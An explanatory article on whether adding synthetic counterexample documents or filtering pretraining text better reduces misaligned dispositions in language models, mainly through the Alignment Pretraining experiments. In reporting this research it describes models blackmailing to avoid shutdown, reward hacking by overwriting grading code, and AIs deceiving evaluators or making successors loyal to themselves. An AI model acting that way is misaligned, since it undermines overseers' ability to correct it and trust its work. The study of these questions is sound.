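# Adding counterexample documents or deleting offending ones to change a language model's dispositions

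## What does it mean to change a model's dispositions by adding or deleting documents?

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. Companies build assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT on these models. The assistants have dispositions, which are tendencies that show up across many situations, such as flattering users instead of correcting them, or accepting shutdown instead of trying to avoid it. Some dispositions come from later training that the developer planned, but others seem to come from the ordinary text the model was trained on first. A developer who finds an unwanted disposition of the second kind can try to change it by deleting documents that show the behaviour (offending documents) or adding documents that show the opposite (counterexample documents).

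### The training stages

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model takes the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly to lower that penalty. Nobody marks which documents are admirable, so the model is trained to predict a villain's speech in the same way as a safety manual.

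To predict text well, a language model has to represent characters as well as phrasing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he also wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what he is likely to do about it. They conclude that pretraining leaves a model with a large stock of characters it can play, drawn from real people, fictional people and fictional machines.

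Midtraining is a shorter stage of the same next-token prediction on selected text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, from among those the model has already learned. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights through all three stages to compare adding documents with deleting them. It used 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining, 50 billion tokens in midtraining, and about 4 billion tokens of conversations in the first part of post-training.

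Deleting a document affects only models that have not yet been trained on it. After training, the document's influence is mixed into the weights with everything else, so removing the file does not change the model. To remove that influence, the developer has to retrain from a point before the document was used, which for pretraining text means from the start. Each full run by Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of processing time on H100s, a type of data-centre chip, and their models are far smaller than commercial ones.

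Documents can be added at any stage of training. Tice and colleagues tried adding them throughout pretraining, in midtraining alone, and in a final billion tokens after midtraining. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds them after pretraining and before the fine-tuning that teaches the model how to behave. Other researchers start from a finished chat model and give it more next-token training on documents written by a language model, which is known as synthetic document fine-tuning. All of these methods train the model on added texts that look like articles, stories or papers rather than conversations between a user and an assistant.

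### From description to behaviour

Training a language model on documents that describe a behaviour can lead the model to produce that behaviour. Berglund and colleagues demonstrated this clearly in a small 2023 experiment, which Marks and colleagues recount. They trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the new training text contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. The model had learned a fact about a character and used it when playing that character.

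Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, ran the same kind of experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request, for instance by tampering with the test that grades a piece of code. One set of synthetic documents described a world in which Claude often does this, another a world in which Claude never does, and neither set contained demonstrations. Claude Haiku, a small model, reward hacked in 4.1% of test responses before the extra training, 7.2% after reading the first set and 2.9% after reading the second. But in a separate series of models of different sizes, one did not get worse on the first set and the smallest did not get better on the second. The training also used a lot of text, at least 92 million tokens per set, each read three times, which Hu and colleagues name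 as a key limitation. The effect exists, but it looks modest from this experiment alone.

Ordinary training text includes decades of science fiction about machines that deceive their makers, and many research papers about the same danger. A model that learns from these sources how "an AI" behaves, and is then told to act as an AI assistant, may behave the way they describe. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this concern in a March 2025 post under the name TurnTrout (2025), *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. "Misalignment" here means acting against what developers and users intend. A model's learned prior for a character is the behaviour it predicts for that character based on its ordinary training text. The hypothesis is that models have a bad learned prior for "AI" because they were trained on writing about bad AIs.

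Deployed models show some signs of such a prior. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from cautionary tales about runaway AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that particular goal. But the opening called for a secret goal, so the episode shows which character the model has learned and little about how often it adopts that character unprompted.

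The AI Futures Project doubts that the prior matters much. Some readers of its *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI escapes its developers' control, complained that such writing might bring about what it warns of. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* answers that post-training matters far more than pretraining. Claude does not behave like the Terminator, but it does seem to share its parent company's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most internet text and most fictional robots lack. The documents in the reward-hacking experiment arrived in a concentrated burst of extra training, which makes them much more salient than the same pages scattered through a whole corpus.

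Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. Nearly all of those models' safety training was ordinary chat, but the blackmail occurred when the model was working on its own with software tools. The paper's explanation is that the model hadn't been trained for such a situation, so it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on its learned prior. In a related test, the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had changed how the model represented Claude but not AIs in general. If this explanation is correct, the AI Futures Project can be right about situations that post-training covers and wrong about the rest. It is still an inference that the prior comes from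 science fiction. Turner also told Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical". The direct way to test the hypothesis is to change the training text and train the model again.

### The two edits, exactly

Deleting documents from a training corpus D means removing the set O that a filter flags and replacing it with the same amount of text, resampled from the documents that remain. This keeps the corpus the same size, so a change in behaviour cannot be due simply to training on less text. Tice and colleagues flagged 9.3% of their pretraining text, which left 453.5 billion unique tokens. They repeated enough of these to get back to 500 billion, so the model was trained on the average remaining document about 1.1 times.

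A filter seldom removes exactly what the developer objects to. Tice and colleagues used lists of forbidden terms, which caught general discussion of AI as well as hostile mentions of intelligent non-human beings such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Such a filter would probably remove both a text like *AI 2027* and a neutral news article about chatbots. The model is then trained on few stories about AIs, whether treacherous or trustworthy.

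Addition means training on D plus a set C of counterexample documents, while leaving the offending documents in D. The dose is the size of C, measured in tokens or as the share |C| / (|D| + |C|). Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens to 500 billion, a share of about 1%. C may consist of extra copies of real documents, which researchers call upsampling, though they also use that word for adding synthetic texts. Repeating real documents limits the developer to what people have already written, whereas a synthetic document can show the wanted behaviour exactly where a reader of science fiction would expect the unwanted one.

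When documents are added late, in a separate training stage, no large corpus dilutes them, so experimenters usually mix in ordinary text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and opened every synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model was not trained to predict. Without these precautions, the models brought up the new material in answer to unrelated questions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one-to-one mixture. "Half the text" in such an experiment therefore means half of a short final stage, and the added documents may still be a tiny part of all the text the model was trained on.

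### Making synthetic documents

Suppose a developer worries about what an AI will do when it designs its own successor and can pass on either its developers' goals or its own. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 faces this choice and sets out to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4. The developer wants texts in which the AI passes on its developers' goals instead.

The usual pipeline begins with what Slocum and colleagues call a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the target statement is true. For the successor case, it might describe how AIs came to pass on their developers' goals, who checked them, and what followed. Without this detail, different documents would describe the statement's consequences differently. A language model uses the description to list document types, such as textbook chapters, news reports and film summaries, then proposes specific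 ideas within each type and writes out each idea in full. Finally, it criticises and revises the drafts.

The pipeline in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type. That makes 33,000 ideas, each of which yields between one and ten documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a corpus of about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens, for which a large Claude model wrote the universe context and a small, cheap one wrote the documents. All these steps are meant to make the documents varied. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on paraphrases of the universe context, it carried the new belief over to related questions less well.

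Tice and colleagues generated their documents directly from test questions. Their prompt gave the writing model a situation, the action the AI takes and the action it declines. It asked for a document in a given form explaining why the AI chose one action and rejected the other, without copying the wording of the options. For the successor case, one offending document is a textbook chapter in which the AI passes its own goals on to the new model while appearing to its evaluators to follow the official specification. The matching counterexample document, "Aligning a Successor AI to Official Goals", presents the same dilemma and themes and describes the temptation just as plainly, but the AI picks the design that makes the successor adopt the developers' goals.

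Other documents in the collection cover a wider range of subjects. "Seed of Alignment", for example, is the synopsis of an imaginary film about an AI called Lumen, which builds successors that will build their own successors. Lumen could pursue raw capability and rely on controls to restrain its descendants. But its simulations indicate that a small drift in values grows with each generation, so it commits to the slow work of passing on good values.

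In the matching test question, the model is designing its successor and must choose between techniques that would make the new model adopt the developers' goals and techniques that would make it loyal to the current model's goals. The question addresses the model as "you", while the documents were about some AI or about Lumen. If the model's answer shifts after training on the documents, it has applied what they say about an AI to its own behavior, as the model that spoke German as Pangolin did.

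### Measuring a disposition

That question offers two answers, and Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 like it. A model's misalignment rate is the share of cases in which it picks the answer labeled misaligned. They put each question in eight formats, using four layouts with the answers in both orders, because layout and order can affect a model's choice. The method takes little compute and works on a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and cannot yet hold a conversation. But a model that guesses scores about 50%, so a rate near 50% may not reflect any disposition. Some labels are also debatable. In one question, the AI knows how to make deliberately misaligned research models more effective, and the answer labeled aligned is to share this openly. GPT-5.2, which picks the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time overall, preferred to withhold the dangerous part. The training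 documents were also based on the test questions, so a good score could reflect familiarity with them. Tice and colleagues therefore kept 1,503 of the questions out of document generation.

In open chat, the model describes in its own words what it values or would do, and a person or another model judges its answers. This can reveal reasoning that a choice between A and B would hide, but it can also miss a large change in behaviour. Baines and colleagues trained two models to assign crews to trading ships, first on documents about a charter of rules for the job and then on worked examples. In the first model's examples, the crew that satisfied the charter was always the most profitable, while 2% of the second model's examples favoured profit over the charter. When the charter and profit later favoured different crews, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second 13%.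 In conversation, both models recited the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate.

Simulated agent tasks come closest to measuring how a model actually behaves. The model receives a goal, some tools and a fictional workplace, where the files give it an opportunity to blackmail a colleague, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. These scenarios take a lot of work to build, so there are few of them, and a developer can train a model to pass them without improving its behaviour much elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, hardly ever blackmailed, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A model may also behave well because it recognises the scenario as a test, possibly without saying so.

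Small tests can miss changes in rare behavior. Hu and colleagues gave models programming puzzles along with grading code that a dishonest solution could overwrite. The Haiku model trained on documents about Claude cheating tried to overwrite the code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without those documents and 0.01% for the one trained on documents about Claude being honest. A test of a few hundred puzzles would most likely have found no attempts by any of the three models.

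## If behaviour followed the proportions in the text, how would adding and deleting compare?

Suppose a model reproduced the mix of behaviour in its training text. If 1% of the documents about an AI facing some choice showed it doing what its developers wanted, the model would do the same 1% of the time. No real model is this simple, and the numbers below are only an illustration, but the assumption lets us calculate how many added documents have the same effect as one deleted document. We can then consider how each complication would change that answer.

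### The arithmetic

In one idealised case, the assumption follows from the training penalty. Suppose many documents open with the same dilemma, and a fraction f of them continue with the wanted behaviour and the rest with the unwanted one. A model that gives the wanted continuation probability p incurs an average penalty of −f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = f, that is, when the model matches the proportions in the documents.

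Let g be the number of documents that show the wanted behaviour, b the number of offending documents, and a the number of counterexample documents the developer could add. If behaviour followed the proportions in the text, the model would behave well with probability g/(g + b). Deleting a fraction r of the offending documents would raise this to g/(g + (1 − r)b), and adding the counterexamples instead would raise it to (g + a)/(g + a + b). Deletion multiplies the odds of good behaviour, g/b, by 1/(1 − r), and addition multiplies them by 1 + a/g, so the two edits have the same effect when a = gr/(1 − r).

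The number b has dropped out. Matching a filter that removes 90% of the offending text takes nine times the existing good text, whether there are a thousand offending documents or a billion. For a corpus with 10 good documents and 990 offending ones, the formula gives these figures:

| Wanted behaviour, starting from 1% | Offending documents to delete | Or counterexamples to add |
|---|---|---|
| about 9% | 891 | 90 |
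| 20% | 950 | 238 |
| 50% | 980 | 980 |
| 90% | 989 | 8,900 |
| 99% | 990 (all of them) | 98,000 |

At low targets, addition takes far fewer documents than deletion because there is so little good text that 90 more documents multiply it tenfold. At high targets, addition takes many documents because all 990 offending ones remain, and a target of 90% requires nine good documents for each of them. In general, addition takes fewer documents for any target below 50%, where deletion would leave more offending documents than good ones, and deletion takes fewer above that. A developer can also combine the two. At a target of 90%, each deleted document replaces nine added ones, while at 9% it replaces only about a tenth of one.

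Changing fewer documents is not always less work. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of writing 40,000 synthetic documents with a small Claude model at about $80. Deleting 989 documents out of 990 requires a filter that finds 99.9% of the offending text and spares the ten good documents. If the filter removes a fraction r of the offending text and a fraction s of the good text, the odds change by a factor of (1 − s)/(1 − r), so they stay the same when s equals r. A list of forbidden terms that catches most discussion of AI, friendly or hostile, comes close to that case. If such a filter still improves behaviour, the improvement must come from something the formula leaves out.

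### Do models follow the proportions?

The older evidence is about facts rather than dispositions. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted how often pairs of words appear in the same document in the Pile, a public training corpus, and tested GPT-J, an open model trained on it. For example, Yutaka Abe died in Kyoto, but his name appears with "Kyoto" in 14 documents and with "Tokyo" in 43, and the model answered Tokyo. In 38% of its errors, GPT-J preferred a word that appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. Among the facts whose correct answer was rarest, the figure was 95%. Larger models and further training raised accuracy but did not remove the bias.

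A later analysis, *Popular but Wrong* (2025), supports using a share instead of a raw count. Among facts whose subject and answer appeared together about equally often, models did better when those joint appearances made up a larger share of the subject's mentions.

These are correlations. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited a stretch of a model's pretraining text and retrained the model on it. Adding documents relevant to a fact tended to help the model learn it, and removing them tended to hinder learning, but neither worked every time. Part of the difficulty is deciding which documents are relevant, since a page can mention Paris and France without saying that one is the capital of the other. The same difficulty applies to g and b, because nobody can count exactly how many documents in a web corpus "show" an AI deceiving its makers.

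*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports the closest test of the formula. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared with one correct solution and one or more wrong ones. A model that matched frequencies exactly would give the correct solution 50% of the probability against one wrong solution, 33% against two and 20% against four. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 56%, 45% and 36%, so the errors had less influence than their frequency would predict. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution lost this advantage in almost every setting, and equal numbers of right and wrong solutions received about equal probability.

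If this carries over to dispositions, the model would not discount the offending text as a developer might hope. Stories in which an AI deceives people to avoid shutdown resemble a consistent rule more than unrelated mistakes, so they would count in full.

Krestnikov's results also show how a test can distort the proportions. When 60% of the solutions followed the consistent false rule, very small models preferred the false answer in 72% of forced choices, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. A forced choice records only which answer is more probable under the model, so a model that slightly favoured the wrong answer on every question would choose it every time. A misalignment rate measured with two-answer questions may therefore change more than the underlying probabilities.

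### What fills the gap after deletion

If a filter removes every document about AI, good and bad, the formula gives 0/0, but the trained model will still do something when told that it is an AI. It may draw on how people behave, or on how other characters in its training text behave when someone threatens them.

We can represent this by giving the model a default probability q of behaving well, counted as k extra documents. The probability becomes (g + kq)/(g + b + k). With k = 100 and q = 50%, the corpus with 10 good and 990 offending documents now starts at about 5%. Deleting 989 offending documents raises this only to 54%, while adding 8,900 counterexamples still raises it to 90%. Without the default, either change gave 90% or slightly more.

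If the default matters, the benefit of filtering should level off at a point that depends on the rest of the corpus. Filtering would help if the default is better than the removed text and could do harm if the default is worse. Addition has the advantage that the developer chooses what the model moves towards.

### What a document teaches beyond its own subject

Tice and colleagues tested their models on questions they had not used to generate documents. The misalignment rate fell from 40% to 6% in the model with added documents, and to 22% in the model trained on filtered text. Applied to one situation at a time, the formula predicts no change in a situation that no added document describes. The questions came from textbook material on AI safety, so they concerned the same broad family of risks as the documents. Even so, it seems the formula should count documents that bear on a general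 trait, in which case a fairly small collection could change behaviour in many situations.

But a small collection may also do nothing. The formula implies that every added document helps a little, whereas Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a threshold in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with 70 million weights on the result. When biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, the models memorised almost none of them. At a share of 20%, even training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times barely helped. They suggest that training uses a model's limited capacity for whatever lowers the training penalty most, and that below a certain share, memorising biographies lowers it less than other uses of that capacity. The threshold falls as models grow. It is probably also far lower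 for a disposition, which should take much less capacity than hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts. Still, if a small dose has no effect, a developer cannot conclude that a larger one would fail.

### Late, varied and trustworthy text

The formula gives a document the same weight wherever it falls in training. If a late document counts as much as w early ones, the developer needs only a/w late documents to match a given deletion from the early text. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of added documents by adding them only in midtraining. Late text weighing more would explain this, but so would a full dose that was larger than necessary.

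Models keep some trace of when they learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a model on six sets of facts one after another. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could tell the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy. After the model was trained for 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, against 50% for guessing. A model could therefore treat old and new claims differently, although the experiment does not show that it gives new ones more weight. If it does, the counterexamples' advantage is temporary, because later training will outweigh them in turn.

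The formula also treats ten copies of one document as equal to ten different documents. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training the model for the same length of time on fewer different documents, so that it read each one more often. The repetition did no harm for plausible claims. For one claim that flatly contradicted what the model already knew, belief fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000. As with their paraphrases, using fewer kinds of document made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but a large difference when the model had to reason from it. Extra copies of a few real stories about trustworthy AIs might therefore improve a model's answers to familiar questions without changing much else.

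A document's weight may also depend on how reliable its source seems. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a model on statements that matched invented names to famous people. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag agreed with other training examples, while those with the other tag contradicted them. They then trained the model on new tagged statements that no other example confirmed or contradicted, and it made more use of those with the reliable tag. The effect was small but grew with model size.

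Real writing styles can work like these tags. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, gave a model conflicting biographies of the same invented people, in equal numbers but different styles. It favoured the newspaper version over the novelistic one about 64% of the time. They traced this preference to agreement with other text, because it reversed when they added data in which novelistic biographies agreed with the majority. On this account, reliability also depends partly on frequency, since a kind of source gains weight by agreeing with everything else. That could weaken counterexamples, because a new kind of document about honest AIs would disagree with most of a corpus in which most AIs are treacherous.

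It is doubtful that a source's credibility matters much in synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues rewrote theirs to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and found no real difference in what the model came to believe. Repetition may also give a less credible source more influence. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested conflicting claims in the prompt instead of the training data. In some prompts, a civil registry contradicted a social media user whose table appeared twice. Telling the models to consider credibility and repetition reduced the repeated source's influence but did not fully restore their usual ranking of sources.

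### One model, several characters

The formula gives a model a single probability of behaving well, but a learned prior applies to a particular character. Claude, a nameless assistant and a machine in a thriller would each need their own g and b. Documents about a trustworthy Claude would then improve the model's behaviour when it acts as Claude, but could leave the other characters nearly unchanged. The model might have an excellent average score on tests that resemble the added documents, yet return to its old behaviour when a prompt resembles the old stories.

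Conflicting facts seem able to coexist in this way. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on contradictory biographies of the same invented person. They found signs that separate parts of the network may store the competing versions, with the conflict emerging only in the last few layers. If dispositions behave similarly, deletion has an advantage that document counts don't reflect, because a model that never trained on the offending text has no old version to return to, provided the filter found that text under every character's name.

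## Which edit changed behaviour more when both were tried on the same model?

Tice and colleagues tried each edit separately on the same web corpus and found that adding counterexamples changed behaviour far more than deleting text. They trained a separate model on each version of the corpus, then gave every model the same two-answer questions. The model trained on the unedited corpus chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time. Deleting text about AI lowered this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%.

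Deletion also changed roughly nine times as much text but had less than half the benefit. The filter removed about 46 billion tokens from the pretraining text, while the counterexample documents added 5 billion.

### What they deleted and what they added

The filter used a list of 685 terms. About a third of these were each enough to remove a document. They included fictional machines such as Skynet, the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and technical vocabulary such as "large language models". The rest worked in combination, so the filter removed a document if it mentioned an intelligent machine, such as a robot, and also contained a word like "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

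Tice and colleagues wanted their filter to catch nearly every hostile portrayal of AI, and accepted that it would also remove a lot of harmless text. To check the filter's list, they labelled 529 documents, 230 of which showed AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the corpus. The final list removed 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text. It caught a podcast transcript, much of it an advertisement for a networking course, in which a guest remarks that humans would be at war with any equally intelligent species. It also caught a news report about a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on the ethics of military AI. Tice and colleagues think a filter this crude is probably unsuitable for commercial models.

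Claude Opus 4.5 wrote two sets of test questions. It based 2,671 "article questions" on essays, company blogs, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, and 1,503 "textbook questions" on an introduction to AI safety. For each article question, other language models wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and takes the aligned action, and 2,780 in which it takes the misaligned one. They wrote no documents for the textbook questions.

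Tice and colleagues trained one model on the aligned documents and another on the misaligned ones. They added the documents during both pretraining and midtraining and left the rest of the corpus unfiltered. Writing a billion tokens of these documents cost about $500. At that rate, a full set for one model would cost less than $3,000, compared with about $35,000 to train the model.

Midtraining for every model also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. Without them, a small base model might have scored near 50% only because it had not learned to answer in that format.

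### Results before post-training

These are the misalignment rates of the base models:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unedited, plus counterexamples | 9% | 6% |
| Unedited, plus misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Filtered, plus counterexamples | 4% | 4% |

Converting these results to odds makes them easier to compare with the proportions formula. On the article questions, deletion multiplied the odds of an aligned answer by about 1.8 and addition by about 8. On the textbook questions, deletion multiplied them by about 2.4 and addition by about 10.

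The comparison was not exactly matched, because the models with added documents trained on about 1% more text than the filtered model, and the extra text was synthetic and concerned the same dilemmas as the test. The model with misaligned documents is a good control for these differences. It received the same amount of extra text as the model with aligned documents, on the same dilemmas and produced in the same way, and the main difference was which action the AI took. The model with aligned documents scored 9% and the model with misaligned documents scored 51%, so the improvement must come mostly from what the AIs in the documents do.

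Adding misaligned documents throughout training had a surprisingly weak effect on its own. It raised the misalignment rate by 6 points on the article questions, to about chance, and not at all on the textbook questions. The questions can detect a bad disposition, since the rates reached 67% and 60% when Tice and colleagues added misaligned documents only in midtraining. They have no good explanation for why adding them throughout had a weaker effect. That model's misalignment rate even fell sharply early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents in its training text had not changed.

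The filtered model's scores also suggest that a model behaves fairly well by default. Told that it was an AI, and trained on very little text about AIs, the model chose the aligned answer 69% of the time on one set and 78% on the other. If those scores reflect the default, a more thorough filter of the same kind would not have helped much.

The gap between the unedited and filtered models may be slightly exaggerated. Every question appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. The unedited model had the largest bias towards one position, which would pull its score up towards 50% whatever it had learned about AI. But for most question formats, the base models chose the first answer between 40% and 60% of the time, and a bias of that size would account for only a small part of the 14-point difference.

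### Combining the two edits

Filtering alone lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. With the counterexamples already in the corpus, filtering lowered the rate by only 5 and 2 points. Tice and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from adding good examples and that filtering contributes little.

That may slightly understate the filter's effect, since the drop from 9% to 4% removed more than half of the remaining misaligned answers. On the article questions, filtering helped at least as much with the counterexamples present as without them, multiplying the odds of an aligned answer by 2.3 instead of 1.8. This is roughly what the formula predicts, but on the textbook questions adding the counterexamples lowered the factor from 2.4 to 1.5.

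The timing of the added documents also mattered. When models received counterexamples only in a final billion tokens after midtraining, the filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one on the article questions, at 2.8% versus 0.9%. At such low rates, any of these gaps of a point or two could easily be an accident of training.

### Results after post-training

Users normally talk to a post-trained model, so a difference between base models matters much less if post-training removes it. Tice and colleagues post-trained all their models the same way, on 2.15 million example conversations and then on more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They then repeated the test with several system prompts, instructions a developer places before a conversation. The table shows misalignment rates on the article questions with no description of the model, with "You are an AI assistant", and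 with a prompt that calls the assistant helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | No description | "AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Unedited, plus counterexamples | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus counterexamples | 16% | 11% | 7% |
| Unedited, plus misaligned documents | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 30% | 19% |
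| OLMo 2 7B | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 15% | 14% | 13% |

Most of the benefit of the counterexamples remained. The model trained with them still scored 22 to 29 points lower than the unedited model, depending on the prompt. Filtering alone lowered the score by 4 to 10 points. Combining filtering with counterexamples ranged from about 2 points worse to 3 points better than counterexamples alone, so the small extra gain seen in the base models had mostly disappeared.

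The unfiltered post-training data may explain part of this. It included about 300,000 conversations from a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, so the filtered model was still trained on plenty of text about how an AI assistant behaves, but later than the other models were.

With no description in the prompt, post-training made the counterexample model slightly worse, raising its rate from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject, since their post-training safety examples mainly teach a model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while the test is about AIs that deceive their developers or seek power. The experiment therefore does not show that editing the corpus works better than post-training in general. Post-training examples about deception and power-seeking might have closed much of the gap.

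For comparison, the last three rows of the table show Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, and OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, whose post-training recipe Tice and colleagues largely copied. All three are about the same size as the experimental models. The two OLMo models scored about as well as the model with counterexamples, and OLMo 2 scored slightly better under the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, although neither was trained on the added documents. They are also much more capable, averaging 64% and 66% on a set of general benchmarks where the unedited model averaged 49%. Ordinary improvements in training may therefore achieve some of what the counterexamples achieved, at least on these questions. The experiment did not test how much the documents would add to a model that already scores 15%.

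Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents ended up better behaved than the unedited model under every prompt, and better than the filtered one too. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. They borrow this idea from research on toxic text. It cannot fully explain the result, because this model's misalignment rate had already begun to fall during midtraining. Adding misaligned documents also did not always help. The models that received them only in midtraining or later scored about 45% after post-training, worse than the unedited model.

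### Why deletion did less

Tice and colleagues attribute the difference between the edits to what each model could learn. The counterexamples often show an AI weighing the misaligned action before rejecting it. The filtered model had almost no text about AIs making high-stakes decisions, so it probably didn't know what makes one answer worse than the other.

Their personality tests give this some support. The tests use about 8,000 questions, each with four responses, two of which show a given trait strongly and two weakly. In one, a user asks whether it is okay to destroy someone's business as payback, and the suggestions range from having a conversation to hacking the business's computers. On three undesirable traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), the filtered base model scored worse than the unedited one. On broad traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, it scored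 closer to chance than the other models. Deletion seems to have removed much of what the model had learned about how an AI assistant behaves, including the good parts.

The model with counterexamples scored lower than the unedited model on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which suggests that the documents' effect extended beyond their subject. But the models hardly differed on the broad traits, and post-training removed most of the differences on the undesirable traits.

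Ignorance of how AIs behave does not fully explain the results. A model without that knowledge should guess on the safety questions too, yet the filtered model chose the aligned answer well over half the time. It may have relied on what it learned about honesty, rules and responsibility from the rest of the corpus, and those lessons would apply to an AI as much as to an employee. Seeing an AI face a dilemma is not enough either. The misaligned documents presented the same dilemmas and gave reasons for the AI's choice, but the base model trained on them did no better than the unedited one. The counterexamples seem to add a resolved case, from which the model can learn both what tempts the AI and what it does about it.

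### How fair was the comparison?

The filter also deleted neutral writing about AI, so the experiment compares a corpus with very little about AI to one with everything about AI plus several million good examples. A developer might prefer to delete only the hostile portrayals. Such a filter could do better than 31%, because the corpus would still describe ordinary, harmless AI systems, but it is hard to guess how much better. Tice and colleagues describe natural examples of well-behaved AIs as rare, so even a perfect filter would leave few documents that show an AI resisting temptation.

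The counterexample model did just as well on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents, as on the article questions, but the two sets are quite similar. In one article question, the model discovers a vulnerability that would let it copy itself to an outside server. In one textbook question, it discovers a way past several layers of safety defences. In both, it must either exploit the discovery or report it. A model that had learned from thousands of documents that AIs report such discoveries would get both right.

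The same language model also wrote both sets, and it repeats certain patterns. The aligned answer often involves telling a human, and it often mentions a cost using the words "even though". A model could score well by choosing answers with these features. The textbook results therefore show that the lesson carries over to new dilemmas of a familiar kind, which is useful but doesn't establish a general change in character. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction about kindly AIs, which resembled the questions much less and raised the scores far less.

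Several checks suggest the questions measure something real. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer 99% of the time when Tice and colleagues instructed it to answer as a misaligned AI would. Their own models also chose the misaligned answer much more often after fine-tuning on harmful advice, which is known to make models behave badly in many other ways. A good score is harder to interpret, because a model can give the expected answer without being disposed to act on it.

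Each version of the corpus also had only one training run. The study's margins of error, usually a point or two, cover variation from the wording and order of the questions, but not from repeating the training with a different random starting point. The unedited model adds some further uncertainty because its pretraining came from an earlier project. A 36-point difference is unlikely to disappear in a repeat, especially as similar drops appeared when the counterexamples came later in training or went into the filtered corpus. But the 5-point benefit of filtering on top of counterexamples and the 6-point effect of the misaligned documents could well disappear.

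None of the models carried out tasks with tools, because models this size are not good enough at it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* later tried the same documents on a more capable model and found smaller differences even on the two-answer questions.

### The cost in general ability

Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained models on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The unedited model averaged 49%, the filtered model 48%, and the model with counterexamples throughout training 45%. Adding the counterexamples only in midtraining or later gave an average of 47%. They describe this drop of 2 to 4 points as minimal.

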